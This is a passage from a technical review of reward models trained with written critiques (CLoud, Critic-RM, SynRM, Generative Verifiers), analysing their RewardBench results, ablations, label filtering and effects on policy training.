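| Critic | Plain pairs needed to match 5,000 with critiques | Plain pairs per critiqued pair | Plain pairs per critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | More than 200,000 | More than 40 | More than 20 |
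| Command R+ | About 90,000 | 18 | 9 |
| Command R | About 62,000 | 12 | 6 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | About 62,000 | 12 | 6 |

Small differences in accuracy have a large effect on even these lower rates. Command R+ beat Command R as a critic by about two points on this starting model, which translates into 28,000 extra pairs. Ye and colleagues trained a plain model on 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, and the 62,000 and 90,000 figures are estimates from linear interpolation between those two results.

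The average also combines categories in which more data had opposite effects. At 5,000 pairs, Chat accuracy on the 35B base was 25% without critiques and 38% with GPT-4 Turbo's. Doubling the dataset to 10,000 pairs raised it to 91%, a far larger gain than any critic produced. On Chat Hard, accuracy fell as the dataset grew, though it fell less with Command R+'s critiques. A benchmark with more Chat questions and fewer Chat Hard questions would give a different exchange rate between critiques and additional pairs.

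A more basic problem is that the two kinds of reward model were given different inputs at test time. The plain model got only the prompt and the answer, while the critique-conditioned model also got GPT-4 Turbo's critique of each answer. Some of its advantage therefore came from having those critiques at test time rather than from better training. To separate these effects, one could train with critiques and test without them, or compare against a plain model that is given the critic's verdicts at test time.

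A developer pays for 200,000 labels once but pays for critiques every time the reward model scores an answer, so the cheaper option depends on how many answers it scores. Ye and colleagues didn't use their reward models to train a policy, so the claim is only about how many labels critiques save in reaching a given benchmark score.

The benefit of critiques shrank with more data. With Command R+ as the critic, the critique-conditioned and plain models performed similarly at 200,000 pairs, though according to Ye and colleagues, critiques still gave better results on Reasoning and Chat Hard. They also give 20,000 pairs as the point where the two models converge on Reasoning, but they list no run of that size, and 200,000 would fit their other statements better. They argue that strong critiques remain useful even when labels are abundant, because a model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's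 critiques beat one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. But they didn't train a model on 200,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, so how much those critiques would help at that size is unknown.

### Is it the text or the verdict?

A reward model might use only the verdict in a critique, in which case a developer could ask the critic for just a score. Ye and colleagues tried to rule this out by using Command R+ as a generative judge. It rated each answer from 0 to 10, and they counted a pair as correct when the preferred answer had the higher rating. In a second version, Command R+ wrote a critique before giving the rating.

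| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ gives a rating | 54.6 | 27.7 | 67.1 | 6.7 | 39.0 |
| Command R+ writes a critique, then gives a rating | 56.7 | 36.4 | 72.9 | 36.9 | 50.7 |
| Reward model on the 35B base with Command R+'s critiques | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 | 61.4 |

The reward model appears to beat the judge easily on Reasoning and Chat Hard, but the judge's 6.7% on Reasoning is far below chance. Ye and colleagues found that in many of the errors the judge had given both answers the same rating. Such ties are common when ratings are whole numbers, whereas a scalar reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score.

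RewardBench comparisons can count a tie as half right, since a judge forced to break ties would be right about half the time. If every error here were a tie, this rule would raise the judge's Reasoning score from 6.7% to 53.4% and its average from 39.0% to 69.5%. Ye and colleagues don't report the number of ties, so the judge's average under this rule could be anywhere in that range. The reward model's 61.4% is also in that range, so we can't tell whether it or the judge was better.

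Ties also weaken the second comparison. Writing a critique first raised the judge's Reasoning score by 30 points, and Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that critiques add reasoning and don't merely transfer knowledge. They also observe that the critiques spread out scores that had been tied. If 60 of every 100 pairs stopped being tied and the judge decided each at random, accuracy would rise by 30 points without any improvement in judgement. Some of the gain may well come from better judgement, but this measure can't separate that from the effect of breaking ties.

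The experiment didn't include a reward model that received only the critic's rating. Without this control, the experiment supports the claim that information from a strong critic helps a weak reward model, but not the narrower claim that the critic's written reasons help.

Much of the critic's ability to judge answers is lost in the final score. The best reward model with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques averaged 70.4%, while the same version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 86.0% when it judges the pairs directly, according to Yu and colleagues. One likely reason is that a critic that sees only one answer can't compare it with the other. Another is that 5,000 pairs may be too few for a reward model to learn to tell faint praise from strong praise.

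### Do better critiques make better reward models?

Ye and colleagues also evaluated the critiques themselves with MetaCritique, an automatic method that uses GPT-4's critiques as a reference. Its precision score is the share of a critique's statements that are factual. Its recall score is the share of the reference critique's points that the evaluated critique covers, and F1 combines the two.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
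|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 63.0 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 69.3 | 61.8 | 62.3 |
| Command R | 71.1 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Command R+ | 76.7 | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 71.0 | 65.5 | 64.4 |

LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored lowest by a wide margin, which fits its poor results as a critic. The other four are within about two points on F1, and their order is a poor indicator of how useful they were. Mixtral had the highest F1 but gave the second-smallest gain on the Command 35B base. Command R+ had the highest precision and was the best critic after GPT-4 Turbo on that base, but it was the worst of all six on Command R. Because GPT-4 wrote the reference, GPT-4 Turbo has no score, and the method partly measures how much a critique resembles one by GPT-4.

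Critiques of the same answer can vary greatly in substance. When the answer was a short list of uses for a paperclip, GPT-4 Turbo named specific uses that the list had missed, such as pressing a reset button or ejecting a SIM card. LLaMA2-70B-Chat complained that the ideas were obvious but offered none of its own. Command R+ only praised the list, calling it an insightful critique, while Command R faulted it for not being one. Both had apparently confused the answer with the critique that the prompt told them to write. GPT-4 Turbo's remarks could give a reward model information that general praise or blame couldn't.

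In an early trial, Ye and colleagues also used a small number of human-written critiques, which gave slightly higher accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo's. They give no figures, so this is only weak evidence that better critiques would have helped more.

### The same method on a stronger model

In November 2024, Yu and colleagues at Meta re-implemented the method as a baseline for Critic-RM, in which the reward model writes its own critiques. They called the baseline SynRM. They trained SynRM and a plain reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same preference pairs, so the comparison is fairly clean. The training data were broader than in the first experiment and included public human preferences about chat, helpfulness, coding and safety, plus synthetic pairs for mathematics and safety.

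The table gives overall RewardBench accuracy for different shares of the training data, followed by SynRM's lead over the plain model in points.

| Data used | Plain model | SynRM | Overall lead | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5 | 86.3 | +4.8 | −1.5 | +4.3 | +1.1 | +15.5 |
| 30% | 83.6 | 86.9 | +3.3 | −0.9 | +6.5 | −0.6 | +8.0 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 87.3 | +1.4 | −0.9 | +1.3 | −2.3 | +7.8 |
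| 100% | 86.4 | 87.3 | +0.9 | −0.8 | +2.3 | +0.5 | +2.5 |

The plain model's four category scores at 100% average 86.15, not the printed 86.4, so the lead there may be 1.1 points. Either figure is small enough to be due to chance, but the lead at 10% is too large for that. The lead shrinks steadily between 10% and 100%, which agrees with the earlier finding that critiques matter most when labels are scarce.

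SynRM scored 86.3% with 10% of the data, almost the same as the plain model's 86.4% with all of it. By the reasoning behind the 40-pairs claim, a pair with critiques was worth about ten without. But Safety accounts for four fifths of SynRM's lead at 10%. In the other three categories, SynRM averaged 85.4% with 10% of the data, while the plain model averaged 84.3% with 30% and 87.1% with 50%, so a pair with critiques was worth only three to five without. As before, only SynRM had the critic's help at test time.

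The Safety result might depend on the critic's prompt. Yu and colleagues used different critique prompts for different subjects when they built Critic-RM. Under their safety prompt, the better answer refuses dangerous requests and doesn't refuse harmless ones, which is almost exactly what RewardBench's Safety category tests. They don't say which prompt SynRM's critic received, but if it was this one, its critiques gave the reward model a rule that the plain model had to learn from examples. That would explain why the lead was largest when examples were few, and also the contrast with Command R, where critics with a prompt about helpfulness and correctness made Safety worse.

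Yu and colleagues don't name the critic either, though they mark SynRM as a method that needs an additional teacher model. The gain of 4.8 points would be unsurprising if the critic was much stronger than the 70-billion-parameter reward model, but quite striking if the two were about equal. SynRM is good evidence that the method can work on a strong model, but without the critic's name it is poor evidence about how good the critic has to be.

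Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, like Command R, had already gone through preference training. SynRM still beat the plain model at every data size, whereas five of six critics hurt Command R. So preference training in the starting model doesn't by itself make critiques useless. The two experiments used different critics, training data and possibly prompts, and it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

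Reasoning, by contrast, gained less than before. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo had raised reasoning scores by 13 to 20 points on the base models, but SynRM led by at most 1.1 points and trailed at 30% and 50% of the data. A 70-billion-parameter model whose training data included pairs of correct and incorrect solutions probably had less to learn from a critic about mathematics and code.

The test may also understate the benefit. Yu and colleagues noticed that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, most of the preferred answers are human-written and the rejected ones come from GPT-4. The two kinds present the final result differently, so a reward model can tell them apart without checking any mathematics. When Yu and colleagues gave the rejected answers the same format as the preferred ones, the plain model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost less than a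 percentage point. They didn't run this check on SynRM. If SynRM also relied less on format than the plain model, the original test understates its lead on mathematics. The Reasoning scores in the first experiment come from the same pairs.

### Critics of 2025 and 2026

Both papers appeared in conference proceedings in April 2025, but neither added a newer critic. The strongest critic named in either paper for this method is a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models. The 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues doesn't test a newer untuned critic, because they trained theirs.

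The older results support conflicting predictions about current models. On the base models, stronger critics generally helped more, so a current critic should beat GPT-4 Turbo. But stronger starting models gained less, and today's reward models start from much better language models than LLaMA2-7B. The benefit probably depends on how much stronger the critic is than the reward model, and a developer who builds a reward model on the best model available has no stronger critic to use.

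A new experiment would need a harder test than RewardBench, such as RewardBench 2. The two leading reward models that Ye and colleagues list from October 2024 already averaged about 94% on RewardBench, compared with 70.4% for their own best model.

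## Experiments that teach the reward model to write its own critiques

Developers can train the reward model to write its own critiques instead of depending on an outside critic. The reward model still has to produce text for every answer, but an 8-billion-parameter model needs only about a fiftieth of the computation per word that a 405-billion-parameter critic does. However, a small model is usually a weaker critic.

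Three versions of this idea appeared between August and November 2024. They differ most in where the training critiques come from and how strictly the researchers selected them, and the results suggest that selection matters a great deal.

### CLoud: learning from a much larger critic

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes CLoud, a reward model that keeps the language model's original output layer, or "head", and has a second head for scoring. The model uses the language head to write a critique of the answer, and the scoring head then produces a score from the prompt, the answer and the critique.

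The prompts came from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt. The untuned critic, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, assessed one answer at a time for helpfulness, relevance, concision and omissions. It was instructed not to worry about politeness and not to give a numerical score.

Training then had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the future reward model to reproduce the 405B model's critiques.
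2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every answer in the dataset, and discard the 405B model's.
3. Add the scoring head and train the whole model on these self-generated critiques, with a joint loss: the preference loss plus λ times the text loss.

The text term keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score. Its best weight, λ, was 1.25 for the 8B model and 0.75 for the 70B model. Ankner and colleagues trained both from Llama 3 base models and compared each with a plain reward model trained on the same pairs.

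On RewardBench, CLoud beat the plain model by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 points at 70B. The 8B CLoud model also outscored the plain 70B model on Chat and Safety. These gains are too large to come from the choice of test pairs.

The researchers also used the reward models for best-of-16 selection on ArenaHard, a set of 500 demanding user requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the 16 candidates, and the selected answer was compared with one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. CLoud raised the win rate by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 points at 70B, although accuracy had improved more at 70B.

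The 405B model that wrote the critiques also chose the winner of every training pair, so the data contain no human preferences. The critiques explain the preferences of the model that supplied the labels, which probably makes them more useful for predicting those labels than for predicting a person's choice. The same model judged the ArenaHard contests, and the win rates may favor CLoud because it learned from the judge's critiques as well as its labels. RewardBench is the fairer test because its labels come from elsewhere.

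Unlike the plain model, CLoud has trained on a large amount of text from a stronger model and writes a critique before it scores an answer. Testing a version that trained on the critiques but scored answers without writing any would show how much of the gain came from each difference.

### When the training critiques are too good

Step 2 replaces a strong critic's text with a weaker one's, which looks wasteful. Ankner and colleagues tested this step by training the scoring head on the 405B model's critiques instead. At test time, this version used critiques it wrote itself, as CLoud does. The table shows differences in percentage points, and the last column is the sum of the previous two.

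| Measure | Model size | CLoud against plain model | Effect of training on the 405B model's critiques | Result against plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 8B | +4.65 | −5.60 | −0.95 |
| RewardBench accuracy | 70B | +5.84 | −3.03 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16 win rate | 8B | +1.84 | −3.31 | −1.47 |
| Best-of-16 win rate | 70B | +0.89 | −1.56 | −0.67 |

Without step 2, the 8B model scores about a point lower on RewardBench than a reward model with no critiques. The 70B model still scores nearly three points higher than the plain model, about half of its gain with step 2, but it is slightly worse at selecting answers in best-of-16.

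This is likely because the scoring head learns to rely too heavily on critiques. If a strong critic's remark that "the calculation is wrong" nearly always identifies the losing answer, the head learns to give such remarks a lot of weight, and then gives the same weight to its own model's less reliable remarks. The effect would be larger for the 8B model because its critiques differ more from those of the 405B model.

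The experiment by Ye and colleagues avoided this problem because the same critic wrote the training and test critiques. A developer who trains a reward model on an expensive model's critiques and then switches to a cheaper critic should expect the reward model to perform somewhat worse.

A reward model can rank two answers correctly even when its critique is wrong. One RewardBench problem asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The right answer is −2, but the rejected answer makes a sign error and arrives at −1. CLoud 8B's critique of the rejected answer misses the sign error. It calls both candidate solutions, 2 and −1, valid, then recommends pointing out that 2 fails the original equation and that −1 is the only valid solution. Neither value satisfies the equation. The model still scored the correct answer higher, 0.0027 against −0.0149, so its choice didn't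 depend on explaining the error.

### Critic-RM: learning from its own selected critiques

CLoud needs a stronger model to learn from, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have. In Critic-RM, Yu and colleagues avoided this requirement by using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as both the untuned critic and the starting point for the reward model.

For each answer in the preference data, the model wrote ten critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues then applied label filtering, keeping a pair only if the answer labeled as preferred had the higher average score.

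The researchers refined the surviving critiques in one of two ways. In the summarising version, the model read all ten critiques of an answer and combined them into one, which the researchers hoped would keep common, reasonable points and drop odd mistakes. The model repeated this with the ten critiques in different orders to produce some variety. In the ranking version, the model acted as a meta-judge and rated each critique from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only the best two.

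The last part of the method is a weight schedule. Language models benefit from seeing several different critiques of the same answer, but reward models tend to overfit if they train on the same pairs more than once. The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

During the first pass through the data, λ is 1 and the model learns only to write critiques. During the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, so the weight on preferences rises from 0 to 0.9. Constant weights gave worse results, as did learning preferences before critiques. Training for more than two passes brought no improvement.

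Yu and colleagues re-implemented CLoud with the same training data and the same starting model. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| CLoud, re-implemented | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
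| Critic-RM, ranking | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

The ranking version beat the plain model by 4.1 points and CLoud by 2.9. The paper reports improvements of 3.7% to 4.7% over the plain model, which are relative increases equivalent to 3.2 and 4.1 points. The same Llama model scores 84.0% when prompted to judge the pairs, so Critic-RM did better than both its untuned critic and a reward model trained only on labels.

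As with SynRM, much of the lead comes from Safety, where the ranking version gained 10.3 points. Its average over the other three categories rose 2.3 points, from 86.9% to 89.2%. The critic's safety prompt, which includes a rule about refusals, may again explain much of the difference.

CLoud gained only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in the original experiment at the same model size. The new version started from a chat model instead of a base model and learned mostly from human labels, and either change could have reduced the gain. The original 70B CLoud model scored about 83% on RewardBench, below the 86.4% of the plain model in this comparison. A better starting model and broader data evidently improved accuracy more than critiques had.

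Critic-RM's advantage also held up better as the training data grew. This table shows each method's lead, in points, over a plain model trained on the same share of the data.

| Data used | CLoud | Critic-RM, summarising | Critic-RM, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.4 | +6.2 | +6.0 |
| 30% | +3.3 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| 50% | +1.5 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| 100% | +1.2 | +3.2 | +4.1 |

With a tenth of the data, both versions of Critic-RM scored higher than the plain model did with all of it. CLoud's lead shrank to about a point, as SynRM's did. Critic-RM's lead stopped shrinking at around half the data, which suggests it offers something that more labels don't.

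### Results on unfamiliar data

RewardBench resembles some of the training data, so Yu and colleagues also used three other tests. CrossEval covers single skills, such as coding and tool use, and combinations of them. QA Feedback has about 2,000 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. In SHP, which contains Reddit posts, the better answer is the one with more votes from readers.

| Test | Plain model | CLoud | Critic-RM, summarising | Critic-RM, ranking |
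|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossEval, average | 70.1 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| QA Feedback | 58.3 | 59.2 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| SHP | 65.1 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 66.2 |

Both versions of Critic-RM beat the plain model on all three tests. The leads on QA Feedback and SHP are between one and three points, and each score there has a standard error of about one point, so the consistency of the leads is more convincing than any single difference. A rule about refusals is least likely to help on these tests, so the results are useful evidence that the RewardBench gains don't come only from Safety.

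The CrossEval results are too irregular to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that critiques help more on complex tasks. They base this conclusion on larger gains for combined skills than for single ones. The ranking version did gain more on combined skills, with 11.0 points on coding with reasoning and 6.9 on tool use with coding, but it gained nothing on tool use with reasoning. The summarising version gained about as much on single skills as on combined ones.

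The critiques also seem to have improved. CriticBench tests whether a model's critiques correctly identify right and wrong solutions to reasoning problems. The untuned Llama model had an F1 score of 80.8, and the two versions of Critic-RM scored 88.3 and 87.9. The model had no stronger critic to imitate, so this improvement must come from practice on selected examples of its own work and from the preference labels, some of which marked solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect.

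### What label filtering discards and lets through

When Yu and colleagues used the whole dataset without filtering, performance was poor, especially on Chat Hard. A plain reward model also improved when they removed the pairs that the filter rejects. If the plain model's 86.4% comes from unfiltered pairs, as this ablation suggests, then part of Critic-RM's lead is due to cleaner preference data, not critiques. A fair test of the critiques would compare Critic-RM with a plain model trained on the filtered pairs.

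Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the critic's verdicts are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A filter that keeps only the pairs on which the critic agrees with the label would keep the 72% of pairs where both are right and the 2% where both are wrong. The share of wrong labels would fall from 10% to 2.7%. But the filter would also discard 26% of the data, and most of those pairs would be correctly labeled.

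| Critic is right on | Pairs discarded | Discarded pairs with correct labels | Wrong labels among the pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |

The correctly labeled pairs that a filter discards could teach the model the most, because they show people preferring an answer that the model would have rejected. A reward model trained without them gets better at expressing its initial judgments. This is less of a problem with a stronger critic. If the critic were 95% accurate, most of the discarded pairs would be mislabeled, so label filtering should work better with current models than it did in 2024.

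Assuming that errors are independent makes the filter look more effective than it is. If annotators and the critic both prefer long answers, they will make the same mistakes, and the filter will keep those mistakes.

Critic-RM's filter also keeps or drops whole pairs rather than single critiques. If the preferred answer has an average score of 7.1 and the other 6.9, the filter keeps the pair, including any critiques that praised the wrong answer. Ranking and summarising can remove some of these critiques, but the model does both without using the label, so it may keep a critique that contains its own usual mistakes.

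A label filter would also accept critiques that reach the correct verdict for bad reasons. Yu and colleagues present one of the trained model's critiques as a success. The prompt asks for a description of a difficult decision, and both answers tell an invented story about working as a project manager. The model wrote that the rejected story solves a technical problem and doesn't describe a decision, which is a fair point. But it also criticized that story for being "hypothetical or fictional", which applies equally to the preferred one. And it found no inconsistencies in the preferred answer, although the manager in it extends a deadline so that the project can finish on time. The model scored the preferred answer 0.97 and the rejected one 0.07, which agrees with the label, so the filter would accept these critiques.

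### Generative Verifiers: giving the critic the answer key

Guessing is a more serious problem when a critic only has to decide whether an answer is right. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to check solutions to mathematics problems. Each verifier writes a step-by-step rationale, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The solution's score is the probability the verifier assigns to "Yes".

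The obvious way to get training rationales is to prompt a chat model to check each solution and keep the rationales that end in the right verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the rationales kept this way were still poor, because a random guess is right half the time. If a model can find the error in 40% of cases and guesses in the rest, 70% of its rationales pass the filter, and three in seven of those end in a guessed verdict.

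The remedy was to give the critic, Gemini 1.0 Pro, a reference solution to compare each step with. Any model-written solution that reached the correct final answer could serve as the reference. The critic's rationales were then filtered by their verdicts. The verifier never saw the reference solutions, so it had to learn to produce the same kind of rationale without them.

The reference solutions improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A 7-billion-parameter verifier picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Its picks were correct on 91.7% of the problems when it was trained on rationales written with a reference, and on 87.8% when the rationales were written without one. Only the rationales differed between the two runs, so this is the cleanest evidence in this group of experiments that the quality of the training text matters.

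Writing a critique can help a verifier catch errors. In one word problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution takes 80% of $10 and gets $8. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the two services together cost $20 before the discount and should cost $16 after it, and scored the solution 0.0015.

A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without a rationale did about as well as a scalar verifier, or slightly better. The version with rationales did substantially better than both, so most of the benefit came from the written reasoning rather than from replacing a numerical score with "Yes" or "No". The comparison isn't quite even, though, because each score from the version with rationales was an average over 32 attempts.

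Zhang and colleagues also tested their verifiers on harder mathematics than they had used in training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in four sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Section | No selection | Scalar verifier | Verifier with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
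| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The advantage over the scalar verifier grows with difficulty, but the two hardest sections have only about 100 questions each, so the advantage there is only three or four questions. The result on MATH, a set of competition problems, is stronger. The verifier with rationales needed 5 candidate solutions to match a scalar verifier that used 32.

The paper stresses that it needed no model more capable than the one that wrote the solutions. Gemini 1.0 Pro was still more capable than the Gemma models that learned from its rationales, so the Gemma models weren't teaching themselves. But the trained Gemma verifiers outperformed prompted Gemini at judging solutions. As with the image reward model in *RationalRewards*, the student could surpass its teacher because training used the correct answers.

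This method is harder to apply to preferences, because an essay has no reference solution and a critic that sees the human label can make up reasons for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that CLoud's critiques were not filtered for correctness, and they expect the model to check reasoning tasks poorly as a result. The re-implemented Cloud scored 87.6% on Reasoning against 88.0% for the plain model, but the difference is too small to confirm their expectation.

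### Averaging over several critiques

A model that writes its own critiques can write several for the same answer, score the answer after each one and average the scores. Ankner and colleagues did this with up to 16 critiques. Accuracy in the Reasoning category rose by 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. Accuracy in the other three categories didn't improve, and neither did the win rate in best-of-N selection.

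Yu and colleagues averaged over 32 critiques and found larger gains in Reasoning, along with gains in Safety. The table gives the change in points relative to using a single critique.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud, re-implemented | 0.0 | −0.4 | +1.7 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Critic-RM, summarising | −0.5 | 0.0 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | −0.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

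The generative verifiers benefited more reliably from averaging over several rationales. On GSM8K, averaging over two beat using a single rationale generated by always choosing the most likely next word, and accuracy kept rising with more rationales.

This pattern makes sense if averaging removes only the errors that vary from one critique to the next. Whether a critique catches a calculation mistake is partly luck, so more attempts help. But a critic that prefers a certain style will show that preference in all 32 critiques.

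Averaging can also make things worse. If each critique has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict on a given pair, the majority of 31 critiques will be right about 87% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 13% of the time. Ankner and colleagues found that, within Reasoning, averaging helped consistently only when the answers were one or two sentences long. For longer answers, accuracy fell once the model averaged over more than eight critiques. Long solutions are harder to check, so a single critique may usually be wrong on more of them, which might explain this result.

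Generating the extra text takes a lot of compute for what it adds. Scoring RewardBench once takes about 6,000 critiques, and averaging over 32 takes about 191,000. For the best version of Critic-RM, this averaging raised its score by half a point.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later research supports the finding that writing before scoring helps. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed direct comparisons on reasoning tasks and found that generative reward models usually did better than scalar ones built on the same language model, particularly in best-of-N selection. They also warn that benchmark accuracy may not match performance in use, as CLoud's 70B ablation had already suggested. They suggest that systems with heavy traffic may do better with a lightweight verifier or a cascade of verifiers, because generative models are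 slow.

More recent work focuses on whether a critique's reasoning is sound rather than whether it reaches the right verdict. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, warn that training on synthetic reasoning risks over-optimisation because its correctness can't be guaranteed. They instead propose a tree of evaluation criteria in which each path is one line of reasoning. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, train one model to predict both which answer is better and which analysis is better. This is meant to address the weakness of label filtering, which can't distinguish a good analysis from one that reaches the right verdict by luck.

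*RationalRewards* provides the strongest newer evidence for selecting critiques. The performance gap between students trained with and without label-guided, filtered rationales is much larger than the gap between Critic-RM and CLoud, but the comparison is on image editing, and the teacher had seen the labels.

Other projects use different training material. *GRAM-R²* teaches reward models to reason explicitly through self-training on unlabeled data, so there are no human labels to filter by. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques written by people. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) drops the rationales. It trains a generative verifier to compare answers with a reference answer and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward. When a reference answer is available at scoring time, written critiques may not be worth producing.

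The measured gains for CLoud and Critic-RM still come from Llama 3 models tested on the original RewardBench. According to Liu and colleagues, how well a language model judges is closely related to how well it reasons, especially in mathematics and code. Current models should therefore write much better critiques without a teacher. But a plain reward model built on the same language model would also improve, so Critic-RM's lead of about four points could grow or disappear.

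## Effects on the language models trained with these signals

Developers build reward models to train policies, so pairwise accuracy is only an intermediate measure. Ye and colleagues did not train a policy with their critique-conditioned reward models, and Ankner and colleagues used CLoud only for best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

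A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly has 100% accuracy, but if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, the policy gets almost no indication of which ones to favor.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured these gaps by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt. They proved a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the inverse cube root of the average variance, so it doubles if that variance falls to an eighth of its value.

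They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using another reward model as the "true" standard of quality. One signal kept the true ranking but put the scores closer together, so it had perfect accuracy and low variance. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did, including one that ordered only 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because the policy eventually exploits a less accurate reward model's mistakes. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

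Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. When the reward models suited the policy and its prompts, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about the same result, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached. If a gap of nearly 19 points can make so little difference, Critic-RM's lead of about four points on the older benchmark may not produce a better policy.

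The soundness of a reward model's reasons may predict the performance of policies trained with it better than label accuracy does. *R-Align* (2026) reports that label accuracy is only a weak predictor, while a score that also measures the soundness of the reasons has a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance on one benchmark.

### Teaching the policy to explain preferences

Just and colleagues skipped the reward model and added explanations to preference optimisation. They prompted an off-the-shelf model of at most 8 billion parameters to explain why the preferred answer in each pair had won. The policy then trained on the pair and the explanation *c* together:

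$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right) - \gamma \log \pi(c \mid x,\, y_{\text{preferred}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}})$$

The first term is the DPO loss. The second trains the policy to write the explanation, with a weight γ of 2 in the main experiments. The trained policy answers prompts without writing explanations, so using it takes no extra compute. An untuned model writes the training explanations, but it is given the label, so the experiment doesn't test whether an untuned critic can judge answers without it.

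In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 was the policy and also generated the explanations. Training used up to 12,000 pairs of model-written answers from UltraFeedback or Orca. The win rates were based on GPT-4o's judgments on 512 test prompts, with no human judges.

On Orca, plain DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against the starting model, which it reached with 9,000 pairs. Training with explanations reached the same rate with 3,000 pairs, which is the basis for the claim that the method needs up to three times less data. With more pairs, its win rate rose above 66%. The paper reports a gain over DPO of 8 to 9 points at equal data, somewhat more than these Orca figures imply. In head-to-head comparisons on both datasets, the policy trained with explanations beat a DPO policy trained on 11,000 or 12,000 pairs more than 60% of the time.

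Explanations also made the answers much shorter:

| Training data | Method | Average answer length | Exact matches on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | DPO | 2,021 | 34.9% |
| Orca | DPO with explanations | 364 | 35.7% |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 2,066 | 31.5% |
| UltraFeedback | DPO with explanations | 1,299 | 33.1% |

GPT-4o, the judge, was instructed to pick the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" answer. Some of the sample explanations praise the preferred answer for leaving out unnecessary detail. The policy may have learned from such remarks to be brief, and GPT-4o would then have rewarded it for brevity.

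The DPO baseline on Orca also looks unusually weak. Preferred answers in that dataset average 784 characters and rejected ones 978, so if the table also reports lengths in characters, plain DPO trained the policy to write answers twice as long as either kind. An extra loss on almost any sensible text might have prevented this. A fairer baseline would apply that extra loss to the preferred answer instead of an explanation.

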